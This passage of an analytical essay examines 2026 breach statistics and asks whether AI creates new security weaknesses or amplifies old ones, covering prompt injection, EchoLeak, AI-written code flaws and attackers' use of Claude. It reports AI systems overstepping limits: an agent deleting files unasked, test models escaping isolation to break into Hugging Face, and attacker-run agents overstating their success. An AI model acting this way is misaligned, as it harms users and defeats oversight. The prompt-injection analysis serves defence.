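The press release also describes the figure as a share of all breaches, but the figure leaves out breaches from errors and misuse. With those included, about 27% of all breaches began with a software flaw.

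### IBM's 602 breached companies

IBM's survey ranks the entry points differently. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* both say that phishing was the most common in the 2026 study, for the fourth year in a row. They seem to be wrong about the four years, because AICPA & CIMA's *Recent trends in cybersecurity* reports that phishing overtook stolen credentials only in the 2025 edition.

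Different definitions of phishing explain only part of the disagreement with Verizon. Adding pretexting to phishing in Verizon's data gives 22%, still well below the 31% for software flaws. The two studies more likely disagree because they cover different breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that IBM's breaches each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records, which excludes the smallest and largest breaches. In the 2025 edition, human error accounted for 26% of IBM's breaches and IT failure for another 23%, according to AICPA & CIMA. In Verizon's data, errors account for only about 8%. The most common entry point therefore depends on which breaches a study counts, even before considering AI's role.

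Unlike Verizon, IBM asked companies directly about attacks on AI. It studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and says more than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13% in the 2025 edition. If both samples had been random, a rise of seven points would be unlikely to be due to chance. But more companies also had AI systems to attack. If the share of companies with such systems grew by half, the risk for each of them may hardly have changed.

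All 602 organisations had suffered a breach, so the 20% isn't a rate for companies in general. To get that rate, we would multiply the 20% by the share of all companies that have a breach in a year. If that share were 5%, an attack on AI would have caused a breach at about 1% of companies.

The study's 20% figure is the share of organisations that reported an attack on their AI. It may not match the share of breaches that targeted AI, because some of those organisations may have had a different breach as well. IBM also describes an AI-related breach as "an attack on AI models or applications", so some respondents may have counted attacks in which no data got out.

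IBM reports that the most common causes of the AI breaches were compromised software connected to the AI system (27%) and cloud services with faulty settings (27%). Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, puts their combined share at about one in five, possibly confusing it with the share of companies that had an AI breach. If the two causes don't overlap, they account for 54% of the AI breaches. The remaining 46% amounts to about 9% of the companies in the study, and that group would include attacks on the models themselves.

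Whether the 54% should count against AI depends on what counts as part of the AI system. A plug-in that gives an agent access to customer records is part of the system under the wide boundary described earlier. Leaving a cloud storage folder open to the internet is an ordinary mistake, even if the folder holds training data. IBM found similar incident rates for open-source models and those run by outside vendors, which suggests that the choice of model wasn't the main problem.

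These percentages come from only about 120 companies, one-fifth of the 602, so each of the two leading causes applied to about 33. Even with random sampling, a share of 27% in a group that size would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the order of the causes could easily change next year.

### Three figures of about $6 million

The ASIS International headline is wrong about the average cost of a breach, which was $4.99 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*. In its press release, IBM gives $6 million as the average for only those breaches in which the attackers used AI, which may not have involved an attack on the victim's own AI.

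The confusion is understandable, since the page that presents the report also displays "6M" in large type. That figure is the average cost of a breach by model inversion, in which an attacker works out a model's confidential training data from its answers. IBM puts the exact average at $6.07 million, and the average for prompt injection at $5.89 million.

These last two averages probably rest on very few cases, because the 120 or so AI breaches were divided among several types of attack. If 15 companies reported prompt injection, an extra $30 million loss at one of them would raise the average by $2 million. The figures are consistent with attacks on AI being expensive, but they can't show that one type costs more than another.

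### Testing the 92%

According to IBM, 92% of companies with an AI breach lacked proper access controls on their AI, meaning limits on who can use a model or its data and on what the model itself can reach. Whether this is evidence that missing controls cause breaches depends on how many of the other companies also lacked them. If 92% of those companies did too, the figure would show no connection between missing controls and breaches.

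Only 40% of companies in the whole sample used access controls on their AI models and data. If both figures describe the same controls, we can work out the risk for companies with and without them. For simplicity, the table uses 600 companies and an AI breach rate of exactly 20%.

| | Without access controls | With access controls | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI breach | 110 | 10 | 120 |
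| No AI breach | 250 | 230 | 480 |
| Total | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Share with an AI breach | 31% | 4% | 20% |

On these figures, companies without controls were more than seven times as likely to have had an AI breach. This is much better evidence than the 92% alone, but it depends heavily on what "proper" means. The 40% had some kind of access controls, while the 92% lacked good enough controls. eSecurity Planet calls the missing controls "adequate", but Joos calls them "basic" in the headline, which would be a lower standard.

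If IBM used a stricter standard for the 92%, more than 60% of the whole sample would have failed it. If 80% lacked proper controls, for example, the risk would be 23% without them and 8% with them, and the difference would shrink from more than sevenfold to less than threefold.

Hindsight could also make the gap look larger. A security manager whose AI system has just leaked data will probably call its access controls inadequate because they failed, while a manager with identical controls and no AI breach has less reason to do so.

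Companies that barely use AI would bias the result in the opposite direction. They have no AI to protect, so they would probably report no AI access controls, and they can't have had an AI breach. If 100 of the 360 companies without controls were like this, the risk for the other 260 would be 42%.

Even an accurate comparison wouldn't show how much a company would gain by adding controls. If controls alone explained the gap between 31% and 4%, they would prevent nearly nine in ten AI breaches. But a company that restricts access to its AI probably also installs updates promptly and checks its cloud settings, which would prevent some of the same breaches. The two groups may also differ in size, industry and how much AI they run. IBM could account for some of these differences by publishing the results for companies with similar AI use and security elsewhere.

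The 31% and 4% are also shares of companies that had already suffered a breach of some kind, so the pump manufacturer can't use either figure as its own yearly risk. The company would still be sensible to limit what its invoice agent can reach, as in the booking assistant example.

### Why surveys of AI incidents disagree

IBM's figure of just over 20% is close to the one in five from Cobalt's survey, but this is probably a coincidence because the two measure different things. IBM asked breached organisations about attacks on their AI. Cobalt asked about any security incident involving a language model, whether or not the employer had suffered a breach, so an employee leaking data through a chatbot could count.

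Other surveys can produce far higher figures by asking about something milder. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, for example, 82% of organisations had found unknown AI agents. Finding an unlisted agent is a reason to investigate, but it isn't an attack or a leak. Quoting the 82% alongside IBM's 20%, which measures incidents, would therefore be misleading.

An invented group of 100 companies shows how far the wording can move the result.

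| Question | Companies answering yes |
|---|---|
| Has an AI tool ever done something that nobody intended? | 80 |
| Has the company ever had an AI-related security incident or near miss? | 60 |
| Has anyone successfully attacked one of the company's AI systems in the past year? | 20 |
| Did such an attack expose data to someone not entitled to it? | 5 |

Every answer in the table could be true of the same companies, so a headline could accurately put "AI incidents" at either 5% or 80%. Only the last question is about breaches in the sense used here.

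The result also depends on which companies are surveyed. If only 50 of the 100 run AI agents and all 20 successful attacks were at those 50, a survey of only companies that use agents would report 40% instead of 20%. Both figures are correct, but the 20% is an average that includes companies that don't use agents.

A longer period also raises the figure. If 20% of companies had an incident each year and the years were independent, 49% would have had at least one within three years. Repeated surveys of whether companies have "ever" had an incident will therefore tend to produce a higher figure each time, even if the yearly risk stays the same.

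People who have dealt with an AI incident may also be more willing to answer a survey about AI security, especially one from a company that sells it. The sample size doesn't reveal this problem. A survey of 5,000 volunteers could be less accurate than one of 200 randomly chosen companies.

Even a carefully worded survey can't show that AI is the weakest link unless it also covers email, staff logins and servers at the same companies.

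### What insurers have paid for

Insurers have good reason to count incidents carefully, because they pay for many of them. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the two quantities they track, frequency (the number of claims per policy) and severity (the average cost of a claim). Multiplying them gives the expected yearly loss from insured incidents.

The insurer Coalition has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Its most common type of claim in 2025 was business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over or imitates a work email account. This made up 31% of claims, with 0.47 claims per 100 policies and an average loss of $27,000. The expected yearly loss from it was therefore about $127 per policyholder. The figures also imply about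 1.5 claims of all kinds per 100 policies.

Business email compromise and fraudulent money transfers together accounted for 58% of claims, according to Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). This figure doesn't support IBM's ranking, which puts phishing first, over Verizon's, because email compromise is a type of incident, not an entry point. The criminal may have got into the mailbox through phishing, with a password stolen elsewhere, or through a flaw in the mail server.

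Costs also look much lower in claims data. IBM's average breach cost about 185 times as much as Coalition's average email compromise. Both figures could be accurate, since IBM studies breaches that exposed thousands of records and includes lost business, while many of Coalition's claims are for small incidents. IBM's average rose by 12%, while Coalition's average cost per claim fell by 19%. A finance director who multiplied IBM's average cost by Coalition's claim frequency would greatly overestimate the company's expected loss.

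The published claims figures don't isolate attacks on AI systems any better than Verizon's do. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study* sorts 10,402 claims by cause of loss, with categories such as ransomware, phishing, wire transfer fraud and staff mistakes, but none for AI. If the pump manufacturer's agent paid a false invoice, the claim would probably go under wire transfer fraud, just as it would if the bookkeeper had paid it. This is reasonable for an insurer, which owes the same amount either way, but readers can't use the table to compare losses through AI agents with losses through employees.

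Insurance data aren't a fully independent check on Verizon's figures either, because Verizon lists both Coalition and NetDiligence as contributors, so some of the same incidents may appear in more than one set of results. If an insurer charges nothing extra for AI agents, that isn't evidence that the agents are safe. Chubb points out that premiums lag behind the cost of claims, and the lag could be long for a new kind of risk.

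The claims help put the survey figures in proportion. If 20% of Coalition's claims had involved an attack on an AI system, matching the share of breached companies in IBM's study, about 0.3% of policyholders, or one in 330, would have made such a claim each year. This is a rough illustration, because a claim isn't the same as a breach and some incidents never lead to a claim. Many policyholders may also have had no AI agents in 2025, in which case the rate among those that did would be higher.

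## Deciding whether AI caused an incident or made an old weakness worse

People can agree on every fact in a breach record and still disagree about whether to call the breach an AI incident. Two questions make the label less arbitrary. Would the incident have happened if an ordinary program or an employee had held the same access? If so, would it have been as large or as fast?

If the incident wouldn't have happened without AI, AI added a new weakness. If it would have happened but done less damage or taken longer, AI was an amplifier, meaning it made an existing weakness easier or faster to exploit, or made the damage worse. If nothing would have changed, AI was present but didn't contribute to the incident.

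Whether AI caused an incident or made an old weakness worse affects what a company should fix. Suppose the pump manufacturer loses its customer records through its invoice agent. Stricter passwords might prevent a repeat if someone logged in to the agent's control panel with a stolen password, but they won't if the agent followed an instruction hidden in an invoice.

Whether AI caused an incident or made an old weakness worse sometimes depends on whether the AI is compared with a program or an employee. A simple program that reads only the amount and account number on an invoice would ignore hidden text asking for supplier contracts. A bookkeeper wouldn't see the text, but might send the contracts if a supplier seemed to ask for them in an ordinary email. It makes sense to compare the AI with whatever it replaced, which in this case is the bookkeeper.

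Even then, the company may only be able to estimate the probability that AI caused an incident. Suppose the agent would act on 20 of 1,000 false requests, and the bookkeeper would act on 5 of those 20. Replacing the bookkeeper with the agent would then cause 15 extra incidents, but the company may never know whether the bookkeeper would have prevented any particular one of the 20.

The test can also understate AI's role because it assumes an ordinary program would have had the same access. If the pump manufacturer gave an agent access to its whole mail archive that it would never have given an ordinary program, the test counts the access as the cause, even though the company granted it only because of the AI. In an incident with several steps, AI may have been essential to one step and irrelevant to the next.

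### Why prompt injection resists repair

Prompt injection is the best candidate for a new weakness. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, a technical director there, explains how prompt injection differs from SQL injection, the older flaw it resembles.

Parameterised queries fully prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. The programmer writes the command in advance and marks a place for the user's text, and the database treats anything put there as data.

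A language model has no such space. It receives the developer's instructions and the outsider's text as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token. Developers can label the outsider's text as data, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they don't enforce a strict separation between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries fix SQL injection.

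David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but the designer of an AI system should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can use. One rule is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. The invoice agent could then file a stranger's invoice, but it couldn't open the supplier contracts while doing so. David C advises that a language model may be unsuitable for the job if the company can't tolerate the remaining risk.

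Recent models are much harder to mislead. The browser agent, for example, resisted attack in all 129 test scenarios. This doesn't refute David C, because a parameterised query also works against attacks that nobody has tested. But a company cares about how often attacks succeed, and a weakness that can't be fully repaired may do less harm than a repairable one it has neglected. David C writes that SQL injection is now rare in websites, yet it was the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI applications.

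There is some evidence that attackers are trying prompt injection more often. Check Point Research reports that detections of longer malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed in May. It takes this as a sign of indirect injection, because instructions planted in documents tend to be longer than those typed into a chat. That inference is reasonable, but the figures count detections, whether or not the attacks succeeded. False alarms also matter at such low rates. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200, those errors would make up about half of the May figure.

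### Damage with no attacker

Agents can also do damage when nobody is attacking them. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) cites reports of an agent that deleted a user's files without being asked and a coding tool that uploaded entire codebases. Lorica blames the permissions and design around the model, and argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a better one in a tightly restricted system.

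The test gives less uniform results for the deletion and the uploads. An ordinary clean-up program deletes what its code tells it to delete, and testers can usually reproduce its mistakes. An agent can take an action that no programmer wrote. The deletion therefore looks like a new weakness when the agent is compared with a program, but a familiar one when it is compared with an employee who misunderstands a request. As for the uploads, if the tool's makers programmed it to upload everything, an ordinary backup program could have leaked the same code, but if the model selected that action, the AI itself was at fault.

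Lorica applies the same argument to the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The testers had switched off safety filters, and the network isolation was weaker than they had assumed. Weak isolation is an old problem, but an ordinary program wouldn't have searched for a way out.

### Permissions that were already too wide

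Cosgrove (2026) takes the opposite view in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar in October, arguing that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Under the test, this makes AI an amplifier. But an amplifier does create risk in the sense that matters to a finance director. If an agent doubles the expected yearly loss from badly managed permissions, that increase is a new expected loss for the company, even though the weakness is old.

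Centric Consulting's *AI Agents Aren't Creating Security Problems, They're Revealing Them* points out that companies copy permissions from one employee to the next, let people keep their old access when they change jobs, and share files "temporarily" without checking them again. Suppose a salesperson at the pump manufacturer used to work in payroll and can still open the salary files, but has forgotten they exist. An AI assistant with the salesperson's access could bring them up in answer to a vague question about staff costs. The company made the mistake years ago, but until then the files had been protected by being hard to find.

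Parabellyx's *AI Agents Don't Create Your Security Problems. They Inherit Them* draws on the firm's tests of agents in finance, technology and healthcare. Parabellyx accepts that prompt injection is a real problem but argues that building a company's whole defence of agents around the AI layer is a strategic error. The firm sells such tests, and its clients may have worse access controls than other companies.

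Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 90% of agents have more permissions than they need in the applications they connect to. Obsidian sells agent security, and the figure lacks a comparison with employees. If 90% of staff accounts also have unnecessary access, the figure supports the inheritance argument. If only 40% do, companies are being more careless with agents than with people.

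TechRadar's *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones* extends the argument to prompt injection. Its author, Ed Williams, who runs penetration testing at the security firm LevelBlue, argues that attention to AI distracts boards from unpatched systems and weak access controls, which remain the most reliable ways in. Williams sees attacks such as prompt injection as extensions of familiar problems, including input validation (checking that incoming data is acceptable). Verizon's figures support Williams on the importance of unpatched software. But David C's article directly challenges the point about input validation, because developers who treat prompt injection as a familiar problem will expect a familiar fix to work.

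The best reply to the inheritance argument is that the danger of a permission depends on who can influence its holder. When a bookkeeper's access passes to an agent that reads outside mail, everyone who can send the company an email gets a chance to misuse that access. Removing unnecessary permissions limits the damage but doesn't prevent all misuse. To check an invoice, the agent has to read a document from a stranger and look up the agreed prices, so an attacker may be able to make the agent reveal those prices even if the agent has no other access.

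Obsidian describes how some agents run on their creator's credentials no matter who is using them, so a junior employee can reach data far beyond their own rights. This case doesn't quite support the reply above, because an ordinary reporting program with its creator's password would have the same fault, and a programmer could fix it by making the program check each user's rights.

Both sides recommend many of the same controls. David C advises limiting what the model can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model, and keeping good logs, all of which Williams would recognise. They differ more about what to expect afterwards. Correcting the salesperson's permissions fixes that weakness, but a company that restricts its invoice agent still has to plan for the agent being deceived.

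### Four cases

| Case | Would it have happened without AI? | As large or as fast? | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | No, at least not in this form | Not applicable | New weakness |
| Theft of Drift's access tokens | Yes | Yes | Incidental |
| Ordinary flaw in AI software | Yes | Usually | Incidental, sometimes an amplifier |
| Source code pasted into a chatbot | Yes | Probably not | Amplifier |

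EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that a single malicious email could make Copilot send private data to an outsider with no account at the company, without the user clicking on anything. The attack had to get past several defences, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions. An ordinary search program with the same access would have indexed the email and done nothing more. An employee might fall for a fraudulent request, but only after reading it and deciding to act.

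Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, where "real-world" refers to a product in use rather than a known victim. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that EchoLeak had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, that Microsoft had fixed it, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak is therefore strong evidence that AI can introduce a new weakness, but it does not add to the count of breaches.

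Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* having seen the same pattern in about a dozen products. Each combined access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, as restricting the booking assistant's outgoing channels did. That is also why Microsoft could fix EchoLeak even though nobody can completely fix prompt injection.

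The Drift case had far more victims, but AI played almost no part in it. The attackers got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software, according to MWE's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys that might open other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*.

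An ordinary scheduling tool with the same tokens would have given the attackers the same data. They would have stolen it just as quickly, since they automated the theft with a Python program. Descriptions of the product also differ, with MWE calling Drift a marketing automation tool and Enterprise Security Tech calling it an AI-powered sales assistant. The best argument for counting the incident against AI is that some customers may have connected Drift to Salesforce only because they wanted the chatbot.

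AI software can also contain ordinary flaws. Companies use vLLM, for example, to run language models on their own servers. If a malformed file could let an attacker take over such a server, a similar flaw in a photo-printing service with the same access would be just as dangerous. OpenClaw, the assistant used by the booking business, had a documented flaw that any chat program could have. Until a fix in February 2026, one of its messaging connections checked senders against a list of approved people by their display names, which senders can change, as well as by their fixed IDs.

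But a flaw of this kind can do more harm when it gives an intruder control of an AI assistant. The intruder may be able to ask the assistant where the company keeps its data, which they would have to work out for themselves after breaking into an ordinary program. AI would then have amplified the harm, even though it played no part in the break-in.

Employees leaked source code long before chatbots existed, for instance by posting it on public help forums. Chatbots probably make such leaks more common, because they give better help when they have more of the code. Check Point reports that the share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data doubled in a year, from 2% to 4%. If the number of prompts also doubled, the number of risky prompts quadrupled. However, a leak to a chatbot could do less harm than a public forum post, because the chatbot's provider may keep the code private.

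### Code that AI writes

The two-question test doesn't work well for flaws in AI-written code, because the AI may have no access to anything by the time an attacker uses the flaw. Investigators can instead ask whether a human programmer would have made the same mistake. They usually can't answer that for a single flaw, but researchers can compare how often people and AI make such mistakes.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) made the most direct comparison of human-written and AI-written code. They took 787,562 functions (small units of a program) that people had written for open-source projects, and had three AI coding assistants write a version of each from its description. They then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one such pattern.

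| Language | Human | OpenAI's models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The AI versions were worse in Python and much worse in Java. In C, where programmers manage memory by hand and often make mistakes, the human code had the most high-severity findings, with 13,565 compared to 5,941 for OpenAI's model. Adding C changed the conclusion of an earlier version of the study, *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), which covered only Python and Java and concluded that AI code had more high-severity flaws.

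The result for C also depends on how the findings are counted. The AI functions were on average less than half as long as the human ones, probably in part because they left out error handling and other checks. When the findings are divided by average function length, all three AI assistants have more findings per line than the human programmers. Only OpenAI's model has fewer high-severity findings per line than the humans. A count per function would be fairer if both versions did the same job, but Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI versions often did less.

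The comparison also sets code from real projects, some of it mature, against an AI's first draft, written without seeing the rest of the project. It therefore shows more about accepting AI code unchecked than about using AI with careful review. The models are also no longer the best available. Improta and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks as well, and Semgrep found security problems in its code for about a third of them. That result can't be compared with the 8% for OpenAI's model in Python, because the 600 tasks came from a set chosen for being especially prone to problems.

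*SWE-chat* (2026) studied how people use AI coding tools in practice, running Semgrep on projects before and after each change to count new findings. Changes that people left to the AI, known as vibe coding, added 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for changes that people and AI wrote together and 0.12 for changes by people alone. This suggests that human involvement matters more than whether AI wrote some of the code. But people may choose vibe coding for quick experiments where security matters less, so the study can't show that closer involvement would have removed the whole difference.

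The rates in the two studies can't be compared. Human-written Python had about 7 findings per 1,000 lines in the first study, nearly 60 times the rate for human changes in *SWE-chat*, even though both used Semgrep. The first study counted every finding in a function, while *SWE-chat* counted only new ones. They may also have used different rules.

Several other figures sound reassuring but lack the right comparison. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the vulnerabilities in its sample. But if AI had written 10% of the code and introduced 25% of the vulnerabilities, its rate would be three times the human rate. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found no identifiable weakness in 87.9% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools. But 39% of the files collected involved documentation. If none of those had a weakness,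 about 20% of the others did. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53% of a set of code changes proposed by AI agents caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. That would include changes that fix one flaw and add another, and there is no equivalent figure for changes proposed by people.

*AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI models passed 56% of the 2026 security tests run by Veracode, which sells code-security testing. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) gives the previous year's figure as 55% and the best score in the summer tests as 68%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By late October, Claude and GPT-6 led the ranking, but progress was still slow, according to *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The average describes the models Veracode chose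 to test, not the ones programmers use most. The 44% failure rate also can't show that AI is worse than human programmers unless they attempt the same tasks.

Published flaws are better evidence of real consequences. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had traced 78 of them to AI-written code by 24 March 2026, after scanning 46,831 security advisories from the previous eleven months. It rated 43 of these as high or critical severity. The researchers start from the fix for a flaw, find the earlier change that introduced the flaw, and search that change for a signature left by one of 40 AI coding tools. A language model then checks whether the change caused the flaw.

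The 78 flaws are about 0.2% of the advisories, but this percentage doesn't measure AI's share of new flaws because only 24% of the advisories had a fix that the researchers could trace, and Vibe Security Radar can't detect tools that leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech lab calls an earlier count of 74 a lower bound, not a ratio, in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI had been removed.

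The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Part of the increase may come from a single product, since five of the ten most recent flaws the tracker listed in late March were in OpenClaw. One of the five was the faulty check on display names, an ordinary flaw, but one the tracker attributes to code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

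Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in a public software package. *VibeGuard* (2026) presents the leak as a consequence of vibe coding, because people had publicly described the tool as almost entirely AI-written. But the immediate cause was a packaging mistake, made worse by a known bug in other software. The leak is evidence about AI-written code only if AI made that mistake, because a human programmer who made it would have published the same files.

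## Accounting for attackers who use AI

In the cases so far, the AI usually belonged to the company or had written software that the company might use. Attackers also use AI, which can make a company's passwords or patching the weak point even if the company uses no AI. People often count such attacks as evidence against the company's own AI tools.

If attackers used AI to double their attempts on every way into the pump manufacturer, with the same success rates as before, the company's expected yearly loss would rise from $370,000 to $740,000, using the invented figures from earlier. Only $20,000 of the increase would come through the invoice agent, and the other $350,000 would come through staff logins, the file server and the supplier's old account. The four would stay in the same order, but conventional fixes would become better value. For example, replacing the file server would remove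 $3.60 of loss per dollar spent instead of $1.80.

Headlines often omit this distinction. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents*, a copy of a wire story, makes much the same mistake about Verizon's figures as Hackread and ThaiCERT. A useful incident record would have separate columns for the control that failed and the attacker's tools.

### What 793 banned users wanted from Claude

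Verizon's 2026 report has some of the most detailed evidence on how attackers use AI. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users of its Claude models whom it had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, such as disguising a malicious file or copying stored passwords. The median user sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few users sought help with 40 or 50.

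To check whether AI was helping attackers do anything unusual, Verizon counted the malware and hacking tools in the catalogue that already used each technique. Across 9,897 observations, the median was 55 known examples. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example.

Verizon concluded that AI mainly affected the speed and scale of attacks, "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". It also warned that this assessment might be out of date by the time its report came out.

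The 2.5% is the share of observations that involved rare techniques, not the share of attacks that were new or of users who tried something rare. Anthropic classified everything with a catalogue of known techniques, which had no category for a completely new one, and Verizon says that "rare" here doesn't mean novel. The figure allows for up to 247 rare observations. If each came from a different user, nearly a third of the users would have tried a rare technique, but the true share is probably much lower because someone who tries one is likely to try others.

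Verizon also compared users' requests with its breach records. Of the requests about getting into a system, 44% were about phishing and 32% about exploiting software flaws. But phishing's share of entry points has barely changed. Verizon takes this as a sign that AI may not be making phishing more successful against companies. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because if AI helped phishing and the exploitation of flaws equally, both could become more common without phishing gaining any share.

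AI might also help attackers more with phone calls than with email. The security firm Mandiant, as quoted by Sophos, found that voice phishing had become the second most common way for attackers to get in, at 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. Verizon's figures don't show the same change. Pretexting, which often happens by phone, was at 6%, about the same as the year before.

Sophos's *AI Security 2026* (2026) agrees with Verizon that AI speeds up familiar attacks more than it creates new ones. Sophos, which sells security products, bases this partly on incidents its own staff investigated. In May 2026, they found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. The agents were writing malware and testing it against common security products, and produced nearly 80 modules. Sophos recognised every component, but the agents had done weeks of work in days. In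 their notes, the agents reported near-universal success against the security products, but Sophos's analysts thought the evidence didn't fully support this. The same attacker later deployed ransomware.

Sophos could study this operation only because the attacker left the whole development setup on a device its analysts could examine. Evidence that an attacker used AI usually doesn't reach the victim's network, and malware looks much the same to an investigator whether a person or a model wrote it. Sophos therefore thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any vendor can prove.

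The scale of attacks that use AI can matter as much as their novelty. Sophos cites a campaign in which an attacker using commercial AI tools broke into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks.

### Old techniques under new management

Anthropic extended the data by a month and published its own analysis in June, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 banned accounts, most of which were presumably among Verizon's 793. The two studies therefore rest on nearly the same evidence, but Anthropic draws a more worrying conclusion from it.

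They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, the rise is much too large to be due to chance. But Anthropic devised the scale, applied it to its own users, and chose accounts it knew enough about to classify. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. If Anthropic gets better at detecting the use of Claude inside victims' networks, it will catch more high-scoring accounts even if attackers don't change their behavior. The study also can't cover people who used other companies' models or ran an open-weight model on their own computers.

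The increase was probably mostly from low risk to medium. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of its 793 users rated high or critical, which means at most seven users if it used the same scale. The scores also don't predict whether an attack will work. Anthropic added the points instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score highly when one element, such as a known victim, was missing.

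The accounts' use of Claude changed less than their ratings did. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. This is a modest shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out. Over the whole year, only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move from one machine to another inside a network. These accounts had the highest average score of any group, 56 compared with 47 overall. This is partly because the scale awards points for potential harm, which gives higher scores to people who are already inside a network.

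The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 is the strongest challenge to Verizon's conclusion. It got the maximum score of 100, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because an AI agent linked the steps and decided what to do next. The catalogue has no entry for an AI running a whole attack, so the campaign would have counted as a collection of ordinary techniques under Verizon's test of rarity.

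Verizon and Anthropic can both be right. The individual steps are mostly old, and a control that stops one of them should work whether the attacker is a person or an agent. But a human intruder needs time to read results, look things up and sleep. A company that relies on noticing an intruder on Monday morning may notice too late if an agent can finish over the weekend. Sophos regards the espionage campaign as an anomaly, but it also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that models' ability to attack systems autonomously improved roughly sixfold in 18 months.

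### Repair times

Faster attacks matter most if companies are slow to fix the flaws attackers use. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Verizon measured how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with the flaws on this list. The last row comes from a separate set of records.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
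| Median time to a full repair | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of listed flaws to fix per organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share of affected installations still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |

The first and third rows suggest that companies were fixing about as many flaws as before, since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with a share of all the flaws, but it fits Verizon's view that companies can fix only a limited number at a time.

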